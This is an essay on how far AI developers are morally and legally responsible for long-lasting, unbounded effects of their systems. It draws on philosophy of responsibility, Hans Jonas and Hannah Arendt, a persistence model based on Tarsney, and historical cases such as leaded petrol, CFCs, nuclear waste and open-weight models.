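# Responsibility for the unbounded future effects of advanced AI

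## What it takes to be responsible for an effect

People who make things can be responsible for what those things later do. Philosophers and lawyers have worked out in some detail when they are responsible, mostly by considering effects that occur soon and nearby, such as a broken vase or a road accident. Modern technologies can also have effects that last for decades and reach people nobody could have identified beforehand, and advanced AI may be the most far-reaching of these technologies. Ethicists have not settled how far the makers' responsibility extends in such cases, which is also a practical question for courts and governments.

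Suppose a developer (an organisation that trains AI models) releases a capable AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software, tools or other systems. A deployer (a firm that puts the model to use) has the agent write control software for a water-treatment plant. The software works well. Other plants copy it, and later engineers build on it. Thirty years after the agent's release, a fault in the oldest layer of the code lets contaminated water reach a town, and people fall ill. Investigators trace the fault to the agent. Who is responsible for the illness, and for how much of it?

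### Causing, blame, liability and duty

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" covers several different relations between a person and a harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, distinguishes some of them with an example. A scientist is working with a glass tube of toxin when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would blame her. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she causes the same deaths and is also to blame for them. In both versions she also had a duty beforehand to check the tube for cracks and the room's seals for leaks.

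Causation is the easiest condition of responsibility to meet. Courts in Britain, the United States and the Commonwealth usually begin by asking whether the victim would have suffered this harm if the defendant had not acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this the "but-for" test. Releasing the agent counts as a cause under this test, provided that nobody else would have written software with the same fault. So does the decision to build a town there. Because so many acts count, courts also require "proximate cause", which excludes causes that are too remote or too coincidental. Lawyers have never agreed on a precise definition of it.

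A person is to blame for something if others could fittingly blame them, whether or not anyone does. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it can exist without blame. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) gives an example of its moral counterpart. If you have a condition that occasionally causes seizures, and one makes your hand fly up and hit the person you are talking to, it would be inappropriate to blame you. But she can still reasonably ask why you did it, and if she is badly hurt you ought to help her and call a doctor. Philosophers disagree about the scope of moral liability. H. L. A. Hart tied it to blame, while Tony Honoré thought that causing the harm could sometimes be enough. On either view, someone must still be around to explain what happened and repair the harm. After thirty years the developer may have merged with another company, gone bankrupt,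 or lost the records that would show what it did and why.

Blame and liability are forms of backward-looking responsibility, which means being the right person to blame, or to make pay, for something that has happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see to it that something does or does not happen. Van de Poel and Sand, following the political theorist Robert Goodin, hold that a person with such a duty has to satisfy herself that some process will bring about the right result, check from time to time that it still works, and change it when it doesn't. She can do all of this and the result may still not come about, so a developer could have done everything its duty required in the year of the release and the town could fall ill anyway. A careless developer whose agent never hurts anyone has still failed in its duty, even though there is no harm to blame it for.

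How much checking a developer can do depends on how it releases the model. If the model runs on the developer's own computers and customers reach it over the internet, the developer can monitor its use, alter it or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can copy, run and alter it. The developer cannot recall those copies. In either case, the developer cannot easily recall software the agent has already written, which stays wherever deployers have put it. Someone else then has to do the checking, and it matters that people agree on who. Longo (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster relief, that when organisations assign no roles in advance, people tend to blame the operator nearest the system. In the poisoned town, that would be whoever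 was on shift at the plant.

### Four conditions for blame

Blame has the most demanding conditions. Philosophers usually name two, control and knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The handbook chapter lists causal involvement, the ability to weigh things up and decide, and knowledge. Together, the lists give four conditions, each of which sometimes fails in everyday life.

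To be responsible for an effect, a person must have helped cause it. A would-be assassin is not responsible for the king's death if another gunman, acting independently, shoots the king first. The control condition requires that the person could have acted to prevent or change the effect. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail on a hill does not meet it. The foresight condition requires that the person could have known the kind of effect the act might have. A man does not meet it if he presses what looks exactly like a light switch and it starts a treadmill, throwing a woman who was standing on it to the floor. Finally, the person must be an agent who can respond to reasons, so a dog is not responsible for knocking a vase off a table with its tail.

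Van de Poel and Sand, building on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, divide control over an outcome into two parts. The act has to come from the agent's own capacity to respond to reasons, and the outcome has to depend on the act in the right way. The developer's managers presumably weighed reasons for and against the release, so the developer meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second is much less clear, because a deployer, the plants that copied the deployer's software and a generation of engineers came between the release and the illness, and any of them might have found the fault.

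A person may be responsible for a harm he couldn't control when it happened if he had control earlier. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could do nothing at the moment of the crash, but he knew about his condition, weighed the risk against his wish to drive, and got into the car. The chapter concludes that he is responsible for the injury. Philosophers call this way of assigning responsibility tracing. In the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, his responsibility is derivative because he failed a condition for responsibility at the time of the harm but met it at a suitable earlier time.

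Any blame a developer bears after thirty years will probably have to be derivative, since the release may be the last thing it did that mattered. The driver's case gives only limited support for such blame, because he knew fairly exactly what he was risking, and for whom, over a single journey. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow, writing about learning machines in the 2000s, deny that an earlier decision is enough for responsibility when the machine later acts in ways its makers and users cannot influence. They argue that this leaves a responsibility gap, in which it seems someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

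Under the foresight condition, ignorance excuses a person only if she is not to blame for being ignorant. If the man at the treadmill works in that gym and threw away the equipment booklet without reading it, most philosophers would say that he can be to blame for the woman's broken arm. They disagree more about whether he must have foreseen some harm. Michael Zimmerman and Holly Smith hold that people are responsible only for consequences they foresaw, whereas others include consequences they could reasonably have foreseen. The stricter view would be lenient towards a developer that never thought about the long run, unless the developer realised at the time that it ought to. The looser view also seems easier to apply to a company, since it is often hard to say what a company believed.

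Zimmerman requires only that the person believed the consequence had some probability, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers on the subject require the person to have been able to see that the act would raise the risk. This addition matters for distant effects because the foresight requirement would otherwise be too easy to meet. Anyone who releases anything can foresee some chance of a disaster within thirty years, and that alone gives nobody a reason to act differently.

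### The kind of harm and the particular event

No one at the developer could have predicted that this fault would poison this town in this year. Whether that excuses the developer depends on what a person has to be able to foresee. Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think it must be the specific consequence. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, among others, think the general type of consequence is enough, and ordinary judgement seems to support this view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who skips her preparation, although she knows she needs it, and then answers an important question wrongly. She could not have foreseen the question, but she could have foreseen that she might mislead her students, and that seems enough to blame her.

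British judges reached a similar view about liability. In 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a canvas tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys aged eight and ten went in, and the younger knocked a lamp into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and he was severely burned. The Scottish courts dismissed his claim because no reasonable person would have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords allowed his appeal in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Lord Reid accepted that the explosion was unforeseeable, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the boy's injuries were burns. A defendant escapes liability only if the damage differs in kind from what was foreseeable, so the Post Office was liable even though the burns were far worse than anyone would have expected.

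The poisoned town meets this condition fairly easily, because any competent engineer in the year of the release could have said that faulty control software in a water plant might make people ill. But someone has to decide how broad a "kind" of harm may be, and neither the philosophers nor the judges supply a rule for it. Burns are a narrow kind, while "something bad" is so broad that everybody can always foresee it. The choice hardly matters for a machine with one purpose, because the list of harms it might do is short. People who use a self-driving car, for example, know that it might hit a cyclist. A general-purpose agent writes software, gives advice and carries out transactions in settings that its developer has never seen, so a list of the harms it might do would either be very long or consist of a few headings such as "harm through faulty work". The foresight condition excludes almost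 nothing if such headings are enough, but it excuses a developer for most of what happens after the first few years if the description has to fit closely.

The kind of harm can also change along a causal chain. A pilot who skips her pre-flight checks can foresee a crash. If the crash then bankrupts an airline she had every reason to think was sound, it is much less plausible that she is responsible for the bankruptcy too. Long causal chains tend to contain many such changes, and with new technology the changes begin early. The usual rule is that people are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, but *Once the rockets are up, who should care where they come down?*, a study of biofuels, argues that limited foreseeability is precisely the problem with innovation. The contested harms of biofuels were largely indirect.

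### Effects with no known limit

Effects are unbounded if, at the time of the release, they have no known limit in time, reach or the number of people affected. Effects that die out after a year still count as unbounded if nobody could say in advance when they would stop.

An effect can lack one limit and still have others. Waste under an empty valley may stay dangerous for thousands of years but never hurt more than a handful of people. A false missile alert on every phone in a continent has enormous reach but is over by the evening. Contaminated water in one large city can harm millions of people who all live within a few miles of each other, and if the damage passes to their children, the number keeps growing.

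As time passes, the main problems are that the developer has less control over the effects and that anyone who could answer for them may no longer exist. Effects that spread widely are harder to foresee, because the harm depends on local conditions that the developer knew nothing about. The number of people harmed affects how much the developer owes more than whether it is to blame. Under the rule in *Hughes*, it is no defence that the damage was more extensive than was foreseeable, but that case concerned one boy, and a company that owed compensation to ten million people would very likely be unable to pay it.

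AI systems at the end of 2026 already have some of the properties that would make unbounded effects possible. They work as agents for hours at a time. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that its original test tasks, most of which took human contractors eight hours or less, were becoming too short to measure them. More than a billion people use AI. OpenAI alone said in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). AI also writes much of the code at the companies that develop it, so a fault in one model's work can end up in the tools that produce the next model. A release can therefore reach many people quickly and leave behind work that outlasts the model, though this doesn't mean that any particular release will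 have unbounded effects.

The developer of the agent that wrote the water software may not be to blame for the illness, for several reasons. Even if greater power brings a wider duty, as the philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1973, a wide duty does not make someone to blame for every harm that follows. The effect of the release may have faded long before, so that the illness has other causes. The harm may have been unforeseeable. The developer may never have had control over behaviour that the agent learned in training, later users may have put the software to a use it was never meant for, or a rival may have been about to release much the same agent. So many people may have contributed a little that no individual can be singled out as responsible, a problem philosophers call many hands. The system that wrote the fault may be incapable of answering for anything. If blame fails for any of these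 reasons, the town can still turn to liability, though courts limit how far it extends from the act. The people who decide on a release also still have a duty, even though they must decide before they can know its effects.

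## Jonas's argument that greater power extends responsibility

Hans Jonas was a German-American philosopher who came to ethics late, after working on ancient religions and the philosophy of biology. In September 1972 he told a congress of religious scholars in Los Angeles that modern technology had outgrown every existing moral code. The printed address is Jonas's *Technology and Responsibility* (1973). Much of its wording reappears in his 1979 book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany alone, according to Chacón Aguirre (2023), in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*. Jonas's examples were damage to the natural world, drugs and brain implants that control behaviour, longer lifespans and genetic engineering. His argument runs roughly as follows:

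1. Older moral codes judged an act by what it did soon and nearby. They excused people for the later effects of an act if they had meant well and taken proper care.
2. This was reasonable while human power was small, because people who could not affect the distant future had no need to predict it.
3. Modern technology has effects that are very large, that nobody can reverse and that add to one another.
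4. Because the effects add up, people keep having to act in situations nobody has faced before, where experience is little help.
5. People are responsible for whatever their power can affect.
6. They therefore have a duty to know about effects as distant as the ones they can cause.
7. They cannot fully carry out this duty, because people learn how to do things faster than they learn to predict the results. Admitting this ignorance is part of the duty, and the ignorance is itself a reason for restraint.

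The numbering is not Jonas's. Most of the argument depends on the claim that responsibility extends as far as power, which he states almost in passing when he writes that the whole biosphere has become something people must answer for "because of our power over it".

Jonas begins his account of older ethics with a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at how people plough the earth and net the sea. In his account, this did not harm the earth or the sea, so morality only had to cover how people treated each other. "Love thy neighbor", for example, concerns people who are alive at the same time. Jonas probably exaggerates. Kant is one of his main examples, but Chernilo (2017) points out in *Responsibility* that Kant also called it a crime against human nature to stop later generations from making their own decisions. Still, Jonas's argument only requires that older ethics offered little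 guidance on distant effects, which is easier to believe.

Jonas concludes that ignorance is no longer an "alibi". He could mean that people who use powerful technology are to blame for whatever follows, even if they could not have known about it. Or he could mean only that they are to blame if they didn't try to find out, or went ahead as though they knew. The weaker reading suits the essay better, because Jonas says that full knowledge is impossible and asks for restraint instead. It also agrees with the ordinary rule that ignorance excuses only people who are not to blame for it. Jonas adds to this rule that the duty to find out grows with the power to act, so a developer with a billion users would have to investigate far more than a firm with a hundred.

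### The new imperative

Jonas then proposes that people in this new situation should act only in ways whose effects "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He contrasts this rule with Kant's categorical imperative, under which you should act only on principles you could consistently will everybody to act on. Jonas argues that Kant's test cannot protect the future, because there is no contradiction in the thought that humanity will end, or that people now will live well at the expense of people later. Jonas's rule concerns the real consequences of actions, and he directs it at public policy because he thinks private conduct does not have effects on that scale.

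Jonas also thinks that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness. He admits that this claim can only rest on metaphysics, a view of what ultimately exists and has value, and near the end of the essay he writes that "here is where I get stuck". In his view, the science that gave people these powers has also destroyed the idea that values are part of reality. Fear can restrain people from causing disasters that would hit them personally, but he suspects that only a sense of the sacred would be strong enough to restrain them from causing more distant ones, and he doubts that anyone can bring it back.

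Jonas's imperative covers much less than the argument that leads up to it. Contaminated water in one town does not threaten the permanence of human life, so the developer in the water-treatment example could cause the illness without violating the imperative. The duty to know also applies to smaller harms, which makes it the more useful part of the essay for most of the long-run harm that an AI model might do.

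### Arendt on acts without end

The political theorist Hannah Arendt had already argued in *The Human Condition* (1958) that boundless effects are nothing new. She distinguishes making things from acting among other people. A carpenter has a table in mind before he starts, and his work is over when the table is finished. Someone who acts among other people sets off responses, which are new acts that set off further responses, and a single word is sometimes enough to change everything. The effects of one deed can last as long as humanity does. More computing power would not make them predictable, because the full meaning of an act depends on a story that other people have yet to finish.

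Arendt thought that people had always known this, and also that a person who acts becomes "guilty" of consequences he never intended or foresaw. Her view is hard to reconcile with Jonas's claim that older ethics excused such consequences. If Arendt is right, long reach alone cannot set modern technology apart.

Arendt describes two remedies. Forgiving releases people from what they did unknowingly. Without it, she writes, a person would remain bound by one deed forever, like the sorcerer's apprentice who could not break the spell. Promising makes small parts of the future predictable. Both need other people, because nobody can forgive himself and a promise made only to oneself does not bind. Modern science, however, has begun to "act into" nature. *World Is at Stake* (Čerkez, 2021) explains this as a change from classifying natural phenomena to re-creating them in the laboratory. Nature cannot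 forgive anyone or hold anyone to a promise, so Arendt saw no way to undo what people start there.

In Arendt's terms, training an AI model is making, but releasing it is closer to acting, because what happens next depends on what other people do with it. Unlike nature, those people can forgive and accept promises, but both remedies weaken with time. If residents fall ill after thirty years, the company may no longer exist for them to forgive, and it never promised them anything. A promise to people alive at the release, such as one to a regulator to keep records and maintain the software, could still protect the residents if someone remained to keep it.

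### Whether power alone creates a duty

In his later book, Jonas held that a being that can take responsibility thereby has it. His model is a newborn baby, whose mere breathing, he thought, places a demand on the people around it. Chacón Aguirre grants that a baby's existence may create a duty but doubts that the point extends to every living thing, as Jonas seems to intend. The example also involves more than power, because the baby is helpless and will die without care. Power alone does not seem to create a duty, since we do not think your neighbour ought to repaint your front door just because he can.

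Power seems to create a duty only when someone has a claim that the powerful person could meet or violate. For example, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a view of human rights in which states have the first duty to secure people's rights. If states fail, the duty may pass to whoever is most able to help, because the rights are still a reason to act.

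This amendment keeps most of what Jonas wanted. If people who will drink the water in thirty years have the same claim not to be poisoned as people who drink it today, a developer that can affect both has a duty to both. The amendment does not support his demand that there should always be people, because people who never exist have no claims.

### The imperative without the metaphysics

Jonas later tried to supply the missing basis. He argued that every living thing works to stay alive, so its existence has value for it. Because this is true whatever humans think, he took the value to be objective and concluded that life ought to continue. Chernilo finds this direct appeal to nature "rather naive, indeed troubling". The usual objection is that facts about what living things do cannot show what anybody ought to do.

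Part of Jonas's imperative can be defended without any theory of nature. Chernilo notes that Jonas is closer than he admits to John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, who test principles by whether everyone affected could accept them. If "everyone affected" includes people not yet born, the present generation has a duty to leave them decent conditions. But if the present generation freely chose to be the last, there would be no future people left out of that decision, so the test would give no grounds for objecting on their behalf. Jonas rules out that choice absolutely, allowing that an individual may sometimes have a right to suicide but saying that humanity never does. This prohibition still needs his metaphysics, or some other argument that a future with people in it is better than one without.

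Germany wrote responsibility for future generations into its constitution in 1994, and in 2021 its Constitutional Court ruled against a law because it would violate a right to a future in accordance with human dignity. Chacón Aguirre takes such developments as a partial vindication of Jonas. They show that a court can hold a legislature to something like the duty he described, though not that he was right about its basis.

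### Who the collective is

Jonas writes that the aggregate matters, "not the individual doer or deed". Arendt would have objected that mankind is an abstraction that can never act. The practical worry is that nobody in particular has to perform a duty that belongs to everybody. Chacón Aguirre reports Naomi Klein's complaint that talk of being "all in this together" on climate change may erase the responsibility of the 90 corporations that have done most to warm the planet. Chernilo raises a related problem about sacrifice. Some people cannot live decently now without using up resources that later generations will want, and an imperative addressed to humanity as a whole does not specify what they may take.

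Governments are the obvious candidates to carry this duty, since Jonas directs the imperative at public policy. But he saw that elected governments answer to the living, and that the unborn "are powerless". In the later book he leaned towards rule by experts and was open in principle to "noble lies", which led to charges of "ecological dictatorship". Experts whom voters could not remove would be even harder to hold to the duty than politicians.

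Jonas exempts private conduct because its effects are too small, but that reason does not cover a company whose product a billion people use. By his own reasoning, the duty should extend to large AI developers as well as to states. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh define the group more precisely, using "technologists" to mean the people and institutions with authority over how a technology is designed, funded, managed or deployed, including executives, investors and policymakers. This gives the duty to parties that a court or regulator could identify, though it leaves open how much each of them has to do.

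### How far the argument fits AI

Scale is the feature in Jonas's argument that most plainly fits AI, given the number of people who already use it. Accumulation also fits, because developers use AI-written code to build later systems. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the electric motor, which have many uses, keep improving and prompt further inventions. They write that recent research suggests AI may soon meet this description.

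It is less certain that AI's effects are irreversible. Engineers can replace faulty code once they find it, but they cannot undo an illness the code has already caused. How much is irreversible depends partly on whether developers release their models with open weights and partly on how long the effects last.

It is also debatable whether AI puts people in unprecedented situations. If AI resembles electricity, the history of electrification should be some guide to how it will spread and who will gain. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a chapter by Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi, asks whether AI makes questions of value more acute, and finds that systems with greater intelligence and scope of action pose new problems of control. These positions are compatible, since a technology can spread as earlier ones did and still pose new problems.

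The gap between what people can do and what they can predict also exists for AI, but it may be narrower in one respect. A developer can run a model thousands of times before releasing it, whereas there is only one biosphere to experiment on. However, the developer cannot test thirty years of other people's use in advance.

Jonas's worry about technologies applied to human beings fits AI least well. He feared, for example, that drugging schoolchildren to make them learn would bypass their reason and turn responsible people into "programmed behavior systems". An AI tutor that explains things does not bypass its pupils' reason, though one that manipulates them might.

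Some recent writers on AI have adopted Jonas's conclusions without examining his argument for them. *AGI* (2023), a paper on AI in education, quotes his imperative from a secondary source as part of a general definition of ethics. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025), on the ethics of the long-term future, credits Jonas with the reason for an obligation to future humanity and Derek Parfit with the tools for thinking about it rigorously. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Jonas's book twice, once on the power of technologists to shape the future and once on the need for an ethics that matches technology's impact on future generations. The first citation comes in a discussion of the view that people must bring about the best overall results, which fits Jonas poorly because he thought humanity should continue even if misery prevailed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also want everyone to benefit from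 advanced technology, which can conflict with the restraint Jonas wanted because a technology that reaches more people is harder to withdraw.

The technologies Jonas discussed needed a person to use them, for example to give a drug or alter a gene. When he wrote of technological change as propagating itself, he meant that each success drives people on to the next. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel and colleagues, concerns AI agents that act on a user's behalf, so the path from a release to a harm may include steps that no person chose. Arendt attributed the unpredictability of action to the responses of other people, and software can now produce some of those responses. This may reduce the developer's control over what follows and so weaken the case for blame. On Jonas's argument, however, it increases the developer's duty before the release, because the developer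 is releasing something with more power to affect people.

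## How long the effects of a technology last

Most effects of a technology fade, because someone replaces the machine, repairs the damage or invents something that makes the old problem irrelevant. Jonas thought the effects of modern technology pile up and that nobody can undo them, which is true of some. How much a developer might have to answer for depends a good deal on how long the effects of its models last.

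### A yearly chance of ending

Each year there is some chance, r, that engineers will find the fault in the water plants' software, or that the industry will replace the software for another reason. If r is the same every year, the chance that the fault survives for t years is (1 − r)ᵗ, and the fault lasts 1/r years on average.

If r is 1%, the fault lasts 100 years on average and has a 37% chance of surviving a century. If r is 0.01%, it lasts 10,000 years on average and has a 99% chance of surviving a century. Software probably has a much higher r than either. At 10% a year, the fault would have a 4% chance of lasting the thirty years in the example.

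If the chance r that an effect ends in any given year is known, a developer could say roughly how long to expect the effect to last, even though there is no date by which it must end. A useful estimate is much harder to make when nobody knows r. Suppose that r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The effect then lasts 5,050 years on average, and nearly all of that average comes from the possibility that r is 0.01%. If the effect is still there after 500 years, the probability that r is 0.01% has risen from 50% to 99%. An effect that has already lasted a long time is therefore likely to have a low r.

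Effects can also grow while they last. Suppose that the number of plants running the software grows by a fraction g each year, until the whole industry replaces it at once. If the harm in the first year counts as 1, the expected harm t years later is ((1 + g)(1 − r))ᵗ. Adding up all the years gives an expected total of

1 / (1 − (1 + g)(1 − r))

as long as (1 + g)(1 − r) is below 1. With r at 1%, the total is 100 if there is no growth, about 198 if growth is 0.5% a year, and 10,000 if growth is 1%. If growth is 2%, the product is 1.0098 and the expected total is infinite.

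The expected total is infinite because the harm in the longest futures grows faster than the chance of reaching them shrinks. The harm itself will still be finite, because the industry will replace the software sooner or later. The software has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. In practice, growth also has to stop because there are only so many water plants. When nobody knows r, it may be more useful to look for the limit on growth.

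### Tarsney's model

The philosopher Christian Tarsney used a model of this kind in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how they might affect the far future. A common objection is that people can hardly predict such effects, so nearer ones should matter more in practice. Tarsney represents this difficulty as a constant yearly chance, r, that some event cancels the effect. He calls such events "exogenous nullifying events", exogenous because they do not depend on the choice he is examining.

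An effect, in Tarsney's sense, is a difference from what would have happened otherwise, so an event can cancel it in two ways. Suppose a donor helps humanity survive the next thousand years. If a later catastrophe destroys civilisation anyway, the donation makes no difference after that. Or suppose that without the donation, humanity would have died out and another intelligent species would later have built its own civilisation. From that point on, the donation makes no difference even though humanity is still alive.

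Tarsney imagines a donor who can spend $1 million either on public health programmes in poor countries or on reducing the risk of human extinction. The health programmes would save about 333 lives, worth 10,000 years of healthy life. For the second option, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if it devoted all its labour in that time to survival. The donor's money buys two trillionths of that labour, which raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion. Tarsney chose these figures to be unfavourable to longtermism.

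If humanity stays on Earth at about its present size, it produces some 6 billion years of healthy life annually. The donation is then worth 0.00012 expected years of healthy life for every year its effect lasts. To match the health programmes, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average, which requires an r below 0.000000012. Tarsney considers this very demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone be higher than that.

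The requirement is much easier to meet if humanity settles other stars. Tarsney assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so the resources they reach grow roughly with the cube of time. The donation then does better than the health programmes if r is below 0.000135, which corresponds to an average duration of about 7,400 years. This growth makes the expected total very sensitive to r. Over part of the range, dividing r by ten multiplies the value of the donation by about ten thousand. The total is still finite, because even a small constant chance of cancellation eventually outweighs the growth.

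Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the inputs. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that r is no higher than one in a million. The donation is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the objection if people are willing to act on minuscule chances of enormous benefits, but that condition makes him uneasy. A referee told him that some of his more optimistic assumptions might deserve a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

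The result also depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. If the donor's money buys a one in ten billion improvement in the chance of survival, and the Earth's future population has a hundred times as much well-being as today's, the required average duration for an Earth-bound humanity falls from 83 million years to about 170 years. So the model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for estimating how long any real technology's effects will last. Earlier technologies provide better evidence about that.

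### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley took time off that winter to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey.

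The US Surgeon General called a conference on the lead additive in gasoline in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned there that lead from exhausts would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. In January 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research. The lead industry paid for most of the research that followed.

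The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after it first went on sale. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, but lead stays in bone for decades and in soil for longer, and the harm to a child's developing brain is largely permanent. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that about 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels of lead as young children.

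Those people suffered most of the harm, and the companies never compensated them as a group. Innospec, a leading maker of the additive in the last years of its use, paid about $40 million in American and British penalties in 2010, but mainly for bribing foreign officials to win business, including sales of the additive.

In the model's terms, r was very low for fifty years and then rose, partly because carmakers adopted catalytic converters to meet new air pollution rules, and lead ruins the converters. So the chance of correcting a harm can depend on whether a powerful industry comes to want it corrected.

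### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could kill people if they leaked. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, and nobody had reason to connect them with ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. As late as 1973 the chemist James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

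A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chemical stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them survive the journey. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in 1987. Rich countries ended almost all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

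CFC-12, one of the most common chlorofluorocarbons, stays in the atmosphere for about 100 years on average, so each molecule has roughly a 1% chance of breaking down in any year. In the 1960s production was growing by about 10% a year, far faster than the gas broke down, and the damage to the ozone layer would have kept increasing if that growth had continued. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 stopped the growth, but it did not make the gas disappear any faster, because nobody can remove it from the air on that scale. United Nations scientists estimated in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, almost 80 years after the treaty.

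Manufacturers and their customers paid for the switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals, and rich countries have put more than $4 billion into a fund to help poorer ones do the same. People who developed skin cancer because of the extra ultraviolet light received nothing from that fund, and doctors can't tell which cancers the extra light caused.

### Nuclear waste

The makers of nuclear waste knew from the beginning how long it would be dangerous. Half of any quantity of plutonium-239 decays in about 24,100 years, so each atom has about a 0.003% chance of decaying in a given year. In 1957, the year the first large civilian nuclear plant in the United States opened, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended burying waste in salt deposits.

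American regulators have since had to decide how far into the future a safety standard should apply. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a 10,000-year standard for Yucca Mountain, the proposed burial site for nuclear waste in Nevada. A federal court rejected it in 2004 because the National Academy of Sciences had advised the agency to cover the time of greatest risk, which might come hundreds of thousands of years later. The revised standard of 2008 covers a million years. A person living nearby may receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that. The higher limit is about a third of what Americans receive from natural sources. After a million years, almost all the plutonium-239 will have decayed, but 96% of the iodine-129 will remain.

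A 1982 US law charged nuclear utilities a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which they passed on to customers, and committed the government to start collecting the utilities' waste by January 1998. Work on a permanent site at Yucca Mountain stopped around 2010 after long opposition from Nevada, and the country still has no such site. The government stopped charging the fee in 2014. Taxpayers have paid the utilities more than $10 billion in damages because the government did not collect the waste on time.

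The waste will last far longer than the lead or the CFCs, but it has probably done much less harm because it has stayed in a few guarded places. Early knowledge of harm did not lead to early repair, either. The makers of leaded petrol knew that lead was poisonous, yet governments took fifty years to start removing it. Nobody knew about the damage from CFCs for 46 years, but governments had a treaty 13 years after learning of it. It helped that only a few companies made CFCs and that they could sell substitutes.

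### Published weights

An open-weight model is the clearest example of an AI technology that its developer cannot take back. Its weights, or trained parameters, are files that cost almost nothing to copy, and the owner of a copy can run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the originals, change the licence or sue someone for misusing a copy, but it can't find every copy or force owners to install a safer version. Owners can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

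In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but copies continued to circulate.

Suppose a thousand people each keep a copy of a model, and each has a 10% chance a year of losing or deleting it. If nobody makes a new copy, the last one will disappear after a little over 70 years on average. With a million people it would take just under 140 years, so a thousand times as many copies only doubles the time. Whether people keep making new copies matters more, and they will do that only while they have some use for the model.

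A model file can remain available permanently without having a permanent effect. Hardly anyone needs the 2023 version of LLaMA now, because newer free models do the same things better. An old model remains dangerous only if it can do something that newer models can't and that people have not learned to defend against. That could be true of a model that gives detailed help with a weapon against which there is no defence. For most other misuse, the harm may well end while copies of the model still exist.

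### Institutions and values that AI could fix in place

Tarsney suggests that efforts to change institutions or values probably have a higher r than efforts to prevent extinction, because later people can reverse the changes or make the same ones anyway. Historical examples mostly support this. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god but one, but the old religion returned after his death. The Nazi regime, which Hitler claimed would last a thousand years, fell after 12 years.

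*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would allow people to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It uses "lock-in" to mean that an important feature of the long-run future is uncertain before a certain time and much less uncertain afterwards.

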